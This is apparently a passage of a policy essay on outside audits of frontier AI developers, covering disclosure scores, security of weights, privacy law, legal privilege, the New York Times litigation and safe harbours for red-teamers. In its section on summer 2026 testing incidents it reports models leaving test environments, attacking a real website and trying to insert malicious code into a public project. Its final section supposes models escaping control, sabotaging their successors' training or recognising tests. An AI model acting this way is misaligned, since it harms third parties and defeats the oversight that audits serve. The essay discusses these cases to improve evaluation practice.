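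Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, compute, methods and cost. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on these, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three at most. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their flagship models' weights, but each met only one of the five indicators on the properties of the training data, the one for size. These three companies seem to guard their training data more closely than their weights.

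Companies can often earn a point on the index by disclosing very little. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index team's scoring sheet for OpenAI, gives the company one point on the first 29 indicators, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its training data, although a figure as rough as "4 trillion tokens" would have been enough. It could also have earned the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbade disclosure, but it gave no answer.

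Even rough energy figures can help a rival estimate a company's training compute, though, so a company that wants to hide its compute has a reason to hide its energy use as well. In one of the sample answers on the sheet, a company reports using about 10,000 megawatt-hours to train a model, at a rate of 3.74 × 10²¹ calculations per megawatt-hour. A rival that knew the type of chip could multiply the two figures and estimate the training compute at about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations.

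Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that much of the secrecy is an "organizational choice". IBM met all 34 indicators, which shows that a company can disclose this much and still sell AI. IBM's result is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do so without much harm to their business, since IBM has less of a technical lead to protect and its business customers have more use for the information.

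The index measures public disclosure, but a company might show an auditor what it doesn't publish. The scores suggest that this seldom happens with training data. At most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, named an independent organisation with direct access to that data.

### Real secrets and convenient ones

Even an honest company with a safe model can have good reasons to refuse some audit requests. A training method that took years to find can be explained quickly, and it may lose much of its value as soon as one competitor learns of it. Few people are able to audit a leading developer, and those who can often work with several competing developers and may later take a job at one. The company bears most of the loss from a leak, while much of the benefit of an audit goes to the public. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, agree that many details about safety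 and security are legitimately confidential.

The objection is that companies claim secrecy for much more than this. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. A rival usually learns no more about how to build a model from a risk score than from a capability score. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that capability results help sell the product while risk results may invite lawsuits. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. That figure would give a competitor little technical help, but it could show customers that the advertised scores were inflated.

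Companies often have both commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. A list of data sources is commercially valuable, but it is also evidence for authors who believe that a company copied their books. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. When a company refuses to share such a list, an outsider cannot tell which concern mattered more.

The legal definition of a trade secret could arguably cover unfavorable test results. In the Ninth Circuit's wording, others must be able to profit from the "disclosure or use" of the information. A competitor could profit from disclosing that a rival's model had failed a safety test, so a company could try to argue that the failure was a trade secret. Drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, Farley and Lansang (2025) doubt in *AI Auditing* that any company would openly claim competitive value in its system's harmful effects. But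 in a voluntary audit, a company can decline to share the test results without giving a reason.

Kapczynski argues that trade secrets have always been subject to public regulation. In 1919, the US Supreme Court found no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. In 1937, it upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on each package. Farley and Lansang would extend this reasoning to AI systems, although they accept that courts and legislators will not adopt Kapczynski's view immediately. Courts can also reject disclosure rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2002 when it blocked a proposed law on disclosing cigarette ingredients because the law set too low a standard for when disclosure served the public interest.

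A practical way to tell a real secret from a convenient one is to ask whether an expert bound by confidentiality could see the material without harm. Competitive harm requires the information to reach a rival, so a bound expert with no ties to rivals should cause little or none. If the company still objects, it may be worried about what the expert will conclude. Applied to common requests, the test gives roughly these answers:

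| Material | Could a bound expert see it without harm? | A reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of tests and internal launches | Yes | Ordinary confidentiality |
| Failed safety tests and incident reports | Usually | Removal of unrelated technical details |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Yes | The expert calculates it on the company's computers |
| Data sources and mixture | Usually | Viewing on the premises, with no copies |
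| An unpublished training method | Only if the expert has no ties to rivals | A small team and a cooling-off period |
| A full copy of the weights, or reasoning transcripts in bulk | Often not, because a copy can leak | The expert works on the company's systems |

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. If a company has shown a document to a potential buyer under a confidentiality agreement, it will struggle to explain why an AI auditor could not read it on the same terms.

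The test can mislead if the only available experts also work for competitors. A refusal may be a reasonable objection to those people, and the company should be able to name someone it would accept. The test also does not settle what the expert may publish. A company could let an auditor read about a failed safety evaluation and then use the contract to keep the failure out of the report.

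## Security, hazardous information and personal data

If an auditor leaks a training method, the developer loses money, but other leaks would hurt people outside the company. Criminals could run a stolen model, test transcripts could help someone build a weapon, and chat logs could expose users' private lives. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection against these harms because the person responsible may be a thief who never signed one.

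### Logins, laptops and stolen weights

RAND, a US research institute, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would let an attacker abuse a model almost without restraint. A company normally runs its safety filters as separate programs on its own servers, so an attacker who steals only the weights can run the model without those filters. The attacker can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company cannot cut off access by closing an account.

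Every auditor with deep access gives attackers more ways in. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes twelve ways a remote evaluation could go wrong and rates each by the skill it requires and how much it depends on hostile intent. In the cases requiring the most skill, a state-backed group breaks into the evaluator's systems to steal model weights. An evaluator can also publish an access key by accident or store passwords where strangers can find them.

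The risk grows with the number of logins and with how long they stay open. Suppose each login has a 1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With *n* logins open for *t* years, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99^(n × t).

For 50 logins left open all year, that is 39%. If the company closes them after a month, it is 4%.

In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They reportedly got access on the same day that Anthropic announced a limited testing release of the model, which, according to Fortune (2026), the company had billed as too dangerous to release. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.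 Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment.

The forum members reportedly used the model, but the reports do not suggest that they copied its weights. Anthropic could shut them out by closing the login. In 2023, Meta let approved outside researchers download its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where Meta could not cut off access in the same way.

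Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the LLaMA leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. After consulting 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, they rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, and queries and test results as the least dangerous overall. They judged that stolen logins and access that outlasts the audit make every other risk worse.

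Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions. They recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. Google supported their project, and their ratings rest mostly on expert judgement. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples come from ordinary cybercrime.

### White-box access without a copy

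A company can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the auditor sends instructions through an interface, such as "run these 3,000 prompts and return the activations at one layer", and receives only the results.

Those results are much smaller than the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If each prompt returns one list of 8,000 activations at the same precision, 3,000 prompts produce 48 megabytes, about one forty-thousandth as much. The company can therefore cap how much data leaves its servers without hindering the audit. At a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than five years.

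The cap is necessary because activations can give away weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a list of outputs *y*:

y = Wx.

An auditor who sees *x* and *y* for enough different prompts can put the lists side by side as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

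W = YX⁻¹.

If each list has 8,000 numbers, the auditor needs 8,000 independent pairs of lists, or 128 million numbers, to recover a table of 64 million. The company would see that much traffic in its logs. The company can also return only the result of a calculation, such as a deception score for each transcript, when the auditor does not need the raw activations.

Some audits involve changing the model, for example by fine-tuning it. The company can set aside a copy on its own servers for this and delete it afterwards, so the changes never reach customers. Secure rooms and enclaves can add protection.

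An interface does not protect the material auditors read, such as source code and research notes. In a later report, RAND concluded that the ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights because they are spread so widely. It identified 44 ways to attack these ideas, but found that the basic defences largely match good practice that most leading developers may already follow.

The risk of theft gives a company good reason not to let an auditor take away a copy of a model's weights. The company can also reasonably turn down an auditor who cannot keep a login safe, until the auditor can. The risk does not justify refusing white-box access on the company's own servers, where it is more sensible to limit and log the data that leaves.

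### Hazardous results and unguarded models

Tests for dangerous capabilities can produce dangerous material, such as a transcript in which a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed test records may include information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest removing hazardous details that are not central to the result and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

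How much hazardous information an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor checking when a company tested a model on biology needs only the date and the model version. Checking whether the test was any good requires reading the questions and at least some of the answers. A specialist can do this on the company's systems and tell the rest of the team whether the scoring was sound.

An evaluation's total score is rarely hazardous in itself, so a company that withholds the score along with the transcript is probably protecting its reputation as well as the public.

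The models that evaluators test can be more dangerous than the transcripts. To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators often need a version without refusals or filters, since a refusal can look like inability. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help carry out a cyberattack. Anyone who stole the evaluator's login could do the same, which makes the Mythos case more worrying than a similar case involving an ordinary chatbot.

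### The testing incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, companies and evaluators disclosed a different problem. Models under test had acted on real systems outside the tests, although nobody had stolen or misused the models.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had accessed the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers.

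On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also gone beyond their testing boundaries in cyber evaluations by two outside partners, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Irregular had meant to keep its environment offline, but a configuration error left it connected. A fictional target in the exercise happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's data, although its investigation was ongoing.

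AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so that the models could work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though most of its out-of-scope actions belonged to a single line of activity.

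In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had only general security monitoring, which detected the activity after the fact, and nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

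OpenAI's response on 4 August was mostly a plan. It promised to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how partners report incidents, as well as isolation, login security, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other companies to work on shared practices. The safeguards already in place were those Irregular had added to its test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also announced a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. Later in August, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions on its own research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

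By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under more specific rules, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator must also state the limits of the exercise in every prompt and run a live monitor that ends the test if the model oversteps them. Evaluators should check beforehand that the task is solvable, because models that get stuck tend to look for other ways to complete it. AISI announced similar changes, and both said they planned an independent review with METR.

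A company can fairly refuse to supply a model without safeguards to an evaluator who has just lost control of one, or for a test that has internet access and no live monitoring. A pause like Anthropic's is also reasonable. But the incidents are a poor reason to exclude outside evaluators permanently, because the Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's own testing, and Anthropic also briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations. If a company considers a test safe enough for its own staff to run, it can offer an outside evaluator the same environment.

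### Personal data in training sets and logs

Training data includes web pages about named people, and user logs contain whatever people type into a chatbot, including their symptoms, debts and family quarrels. Some audits require personal data. For example, NTIA says that checking whether an AI system makes discriminatory loan recommendations might require data about the applicants.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. A company covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis to share personal data with an auditor. Consent is one possibility, but a company can hardly ask everyone named in its training data. A law that requires the audit may provide another. In a voluntary audit, the company would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the sharing is necessary for a genuine purpose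 and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. Data about health, religion, politics or sexuality needs a further justification, which is a serious obstacle to sharing chat logs, since users discuss all of these things.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using only the data needed for the purpose. To check the company's claim that it tested a model before any employee used it, the auditor has to match test logs with staff accounts but does not need anyone's name. The company can replace each name with a code, using the same code in both sets of records so that the auditor can still match them.

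Data minimisation can also mean keeping sensitive details. An auditor checking for bias against women needs to know which applicants are women, so deleting that information would ruin the audit. The company should remove names, addresses and anything else the comparison does not need.

Replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the people in it by any means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An auditor might be able to rely on this ruling for a table of dates and codes, but doing so would be much harder for conversations, because the text itself can identify the user.

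People can be identified from their data even after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people with her surname.

Ordinary facts are enough to single someone out. Suppose a chat log shows that the user lives in a city of a million people, works as a midwife, has twins and grew up abroad. If one resident in 1,000 is a midwife, one in 100 has twins and one in ten grew up abroad, and these traits are independent, the expected number of people who fit is

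1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1.

Software that removes names, phone numbers and email addresses from a chatbot log can leave other details that identify the user. If the user is a clinician, for example, her colleagues might recognize her even if the auditor doesn't. The log may also discuss her patients, who never used the chatbot.

Published results can also expose people. Tlaie and Farrell warn that someone could work out sensitive details of the training data from performance or bias figures. One protection is to add small random errors to the figures before publishing them.

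The GDPR gives a company a valid reason to refuse when it has no legal basis for sharing the data, or when an auditor wants to take away full logs to answer a question that needs only a count. Courts can still order a company to hand over chat logs. When neither reason applies, the company can usually remove what the auditor does not need, or run the auditor's analysis itself and return the totals. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it gives a company no grounds to withhold a safety score or a release checklist. The company can replace staff names in meeting minutes with job titles.

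### The industry position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) exactly a year before OpenAI's disclosure about its testing partners. The paper supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Assessors can confirm a company's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

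The Forum says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies should protect intellectual property such as training data and weights. It wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it, and to give sufficient security guarantees, particularly if they will test models with fewer safeguards than the public version. It accepts that assessors who use their own methods usually need more hands-on access, but suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough.

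The security demands have looked more reasonable since the summer of 2026. However, the Forum does not specify how an assessor should prove its readiness, and in May 2026 Hurel and colleagues still found no shared international standard for access. An evaluator with a few dozen staff could spend much of its time satisfying different rules at each company.

The minimum-information rule is harder to accept as it stands. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only what they need, but they add that companies should limit "the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". The Forum describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors, so the company being audited would often decide what information is necessary. This can work if the auditor has a narrow question, such as whether a test score is reproducible. It works badly if the auditor is looking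 for something the company has not mentioned, such as an earlier copy of the model that staff were already using, because auditors cannot show that they need a record they don't know exists.

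## Legal exposure for companies and auditors

A company may also hold back a record because someone could use it in court. A failed test can help an injured customer's lawyer a great deal, even if it is useless to a competitor and contains no personal data. Auditors have legal worries too, especially if they test a product without the company's permission.

### How a finding becomes evidence

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 500 answers about a common drug. The auditor emails the result to the company, which schedules the fix for a September update. In June, the chatbot recommends one of these doses to a patient, who ends up in hospital and sues.

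In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The patient's lawyers ask for every test of the chatbot's dosage advice and receive the auditor's email. They can now show that the company knew about the fault before she asked her question and had three months to act. Without the email, she could still argue that a careful company would have found the fault, so a company that refuses to test can still be held liable. But the email makes her case much easier to prove. It may also persuade a jury to add punitive damages, which generally require something worse than carelessness.

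*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) describes the same problem for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Red teaming done properly leaves a long paper trail, and opponents are especially likely to want that trail if the company cannot show that it acted on the results. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, similarly warns in-house lawyers that their organisations may be "quietly manufacturing a new category of discoverable records".

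Under US copyright law, a court can normally award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 10,000 works, wilful infringement raises the maximum from $300 million to $1.5 billion. An audit report warning a company that its training data included pirated books would help copyright owners argue for the higher figure, because it would be evidence that the company knew.

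### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to get or give legal advice. It can also cover a technical expert's report if the lawyers needed the expert's help to understand the system. Eichen and colleagues explain that most US courts decide whether privilege applies by looking at the main purpose of the communication. If a lawyer orders a test to find out whether a hiring tool breaks discrimination law, the results have a good chance of being protected. Sending a lawyer a copy of routine performance test results does not make them privileged.

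After hackers stole customer data from the retailer Target, the company ran one investigation for business purposes and another directed by outside lawyers. A court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged because Target had kept the two apart. Eichen and colleagues suggest separating AI tests in the same way, with a different outside firm for each track, although no court had yet ruled directly on privilege for red teaming.

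A report meant for the public is unlikely to be privileged, because its main purpose is to inform customers or regulators and publication ends its confidentiality. The company may also lose protection for related documents it never meant to release. For example, if it publishes a summary of nine tests the model passed and leaves out a tenth the model failed, a court may decide that fairness requires the company to disclose the rest. Giving material to a regulator can have the same effect.

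Eichen and colleagues therefore advise companies to disclose nothing from a privileged exercise to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure brief and general. This is sensible for a company likely to be sued, but a company that does so cannot use the results as public evidence of safety.

Privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can question an engineer about a flaw even if the engineer learned of it only from a privileged report. To keep the privilege, the company has to restrict the report to employees who need it for their work. A warning about one product may then never reach the people building a similar one.

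### Protection for audits and prompt repairs

Lawmakers could create a limited legal privilege for AI audits, like the one in US lending law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can test itself for discrimination and keep the results from applicants and regulators, but only if it takes corrective action when the results show a probable violation. Applicants can still find out that the test took place and how the lender ran it. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results, so lawmakers would have to change that rule for audits that end in a public report.

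Many US states have broader privileges for environmental audits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposes them, arguing that they encourage secrecy. Under the agency's own policy, a company can avoid most of the penalty for a violation if it discovers the violation through an audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rules.

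In the chatbot example, an audit privilege might stop the patient from seeing the auditor's email. A company could also route its most embarrassing tests through the audit to hide them. Supporters of a privilege can reply that, without one, the company might never have hired the auditor. The environmental agency's approach keeps the evidence available and still gives companies a reason to look for faults. But a regulator can waive only its own penalties, not the damages a company owes to an injured patient, so the approach would do little to protect AI companies from the lawsuits they fear.

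US courts already give repairs some protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the patient could not use the September update to prove that the company was negligent in June. The rule does not protect the auditor's earlier email, and a repair can give plaintiffs more reason to seek older records. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million chat logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

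### Promises to suppliers and customers

An AI developer may need someone else's permission to share records with an auditor. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer may forbid the developer to show anyone the archive or the price. A hospital that buys a chatbot may let the developer use patients' messages only to run the service. A developer that shows an auditor this material without permission could breach its contract, however careful the auditor is. The developer can ask for consent or write an exception for auditors into new contracts, and it has a weaker excuse for withholding the material if it has tried neither.

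Copyright suits make training data especially sensitive. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that leading developers withheld training data because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. In the best-known case, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

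### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations later joined. The publishers allege that the companies used millions of articles to build their AI systems and that ChatGPT can repeat some of them word for word. In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial. As opponents in court, the publishers' lawyers have sought much of what auditors ask for, including training data, user logs and staff messages.

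OpenAI first let outsiders view its training data in a separate case brought by authors including Sarah Silverman. Futurism reports that their representatives had to use a computer without internet access in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The Times and the Daily News agreed on an inspection protocol with OpenAI in October 2024. In March 2025, the court approved one for Microsoft, covering data used in the later training of OpenAI's models. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), an inspection of Microsoft's data works as follows:

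1. The publishers give five days' notice, and name each new inspector at least five business days ahead. Every inspector signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. Inspectors show identification, sign a log and leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside.
3. They search the data on a secured laptop. They can ask Microsoft to install their own software, normally with seven days' notice.
4. They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy the data into their notes. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying or recording.
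5. To take an extract away, they save it in a special folder. Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object.
6. If the two sides cannot resolve an objection, the court decides.

A protective order, a court order on how the parties must handle confidential evidence, also limits who may see it. Under *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025), from the same court, each side can name up to five in-house lawyers to see highly confidential material, provided they have no role in competitive or editorial decisions. A company can withhold its contracts with third parties from these lawyers unless both it and the third party consent in writing, but the publishers' outside lawyers can still read them.

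OpenAI gave the publishers suing it a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to search hundreds of terabytes of text. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November 2024, the New York Times and Daily News plaintiffs reported that their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works. They also complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and of searches that OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly formed searches and had requested hundreds of irrelevant software tools, including some that did not exist.

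Two weeks later, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search results from one of two virtual machines. By then the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to eDiscovery Today (2024). OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure and file names, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account, later telling the court that a settings change the publishers had requested caused the problem and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

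The publishers also wanted OpenAI, rather than themselves, to identify which of their works it had used, but OpenAI said it could not easily do so. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content. The publishers say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If the publishers are right, OpenAI could have spared them much of the search for their works.

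In May 2024, the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their articles. OpenAI compresses old conversations and cannot search their text without decompressing them, so the parties negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI began removing identifying details from these conversations, but objected when the publishers demanded the whole sample.

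In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and warned that the others could reveal private matters such as users' finances or immigration status. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole de-identified sample. She cited a similar case in which Anthropic had to produce five million records, although OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to do so.

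A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. An auditor could also have good reasons to want the full sample, because a search for article titles will miss an article that ChatGPT repeats without naming it, and no one can calculate how common a fault is from the faulty conversations alone. But sharing the full sample increases the privacy risk, particularly if more people receive it. Wang had already ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to a December filing by OpenAI (2025).

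### Protective orders as a model for audits

The case shows that a company can open its training data to people who are suing it without making the data public. OpenAI or Microsoft would struggle to argue that a neutral auditor could not work under similar rules. A court can hold someone who breaks a protective order in contempt, which is a stronger deterrent than a contract claim against a small non-profit. A judge can also overrule the company when it refuses a request, while an auditor in a voluntary audit has nobody to appeal to.

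The process is far too slow for an audit before a model's release, though. The publishers began asking about training data in February 2024, and the two sides did not agree on a protocol until October. OpenAI blames the publishers for part of the delay, saying it had offered much the same protocol months earlier. The argument over the logs lasted about 20 months. An audit contract could adopt the rules on rooms, notes and named inspectors but replace the judge with a neutral expert, chosen in advance, who settles disputes within days. It should also require a backup of the auditor's results that the company's engineers cannot erase.

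Cost can restrict an inspection as much as secrecy does. HackSignal's *OpenAI's $15,000 Model Inspection Cap Sparks Legal Battle with New York Times* reports that OpenAI proposed a $15,000 cap on the publishers' inspection of its models, while the Times said it needed about $800,000 in credits at retail prices. OpenAI said the cap would prevent "fishing expeditions". That objection is normal in a lawsuit, where each side has to tie its requests to a claim, but auditors often need to look for faults nobody has alleged yet.

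Protective orders also keep findings from the public unless the court unseals them. In September 2026, newly unsealed records showed that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from "largely substitutive" AI products, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The publishers can use such messages to argue that ChatGPT harms their market. Companies that see this happen to a rival have another reason not to show staff messages to auditors.

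### Testing without permission

Testers can face accusations as well. The Times prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles and attached the results to its complaint. OpenAI responded that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and that the prompts violated its terms of use, according to The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*. Unlike a large newspaper, a doctoral student probably cannot afford to fight such an accusation.

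*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness. For example, researchers could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security without breaking those terms. A company can enforce such terms without going to court by closing the researcher's account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers gave researchers an adequate way to appeal.

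Auditors may also face liability under anti-hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and companies have argued that this covers people who break their terms of service. In a 2022 survey of auditors, cited by Farley and Lansang, an auditor who scraped data from websites called the law probably their biggest barrier, although courts had already narrowed it. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles would not commit a crime just by violating the sites' terms. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in another case that people do not break the law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A researcher who sends forbidden prompts from an ordinary account therefore has a fairly strong defence, but one who bypasses a login or keeps returning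 under new names after a ban has a weaker one.

US copyright law can also apply, because it forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

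### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith and report faults responsibly. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Legal protection alone is of limited use, because a researcher who has lost an account cannot finish the test.

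According to the Stanford brief, a review of policies at seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney) found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection. Some paid researchers for finding security flaws, such as a way to steal user data, but few similarly encouraged people to look for biased or dangerous answers. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. The brief reports that in February 2025, still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

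Some companies have since invited outsiders to attack their safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on a whole set of dangerous questions. Participants could do what the companies' ordinary terms forbid, but they had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement. Researchers who want to study a different fault, or to publish without the company's consent, gain little from these programmes.

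HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a broader standard agreement in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service. The agreement protects only research on the adopting company's own systems.

Companies are reasonably concerned that people will abuse a safe harbour. Someone collecting outputs to train a rival model could claim to be a researcher, as could a criminal looking for a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Vetted researchers would still test the product from outside, with no right to see its training data or the company's internal records.

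## Evaluators working inside the company

A safe harbour protects people who test a released product, but some serious failures happen before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises and inside their systems. These embedded evaluators can see training records, unreleased models and internal tests that ordinary testers never see. How much they see depends on their agreement with the company, and these agreements differ a great deal.

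### What tests of the finished model miss

AI companies use new models for their own programming and research before anyone outside can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict that the most advanced future systems will first run inside the companies that develop them. Apollo Research worries that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could at that stage start running somewhere the company does not control, or tamper with the training of its successor. A test shortly before public release would come too late to prevent either.

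Some risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. Even a monitor that catches every sabotage attempt in the tools it covers will not protect a new internal tool until someone connects the two. An evaluator who tests only the model cannot find out which tools the monitor covers or how staff respond to its alarms.

Working on site also helps evaluators study models that can recognise a test. An embedded evaluator can read records of ordinary work that a model did for the company's staff, when there were fewer signs of a test. Training records can also show whether the company accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, for example by giving a model credit for getting round a restriction.

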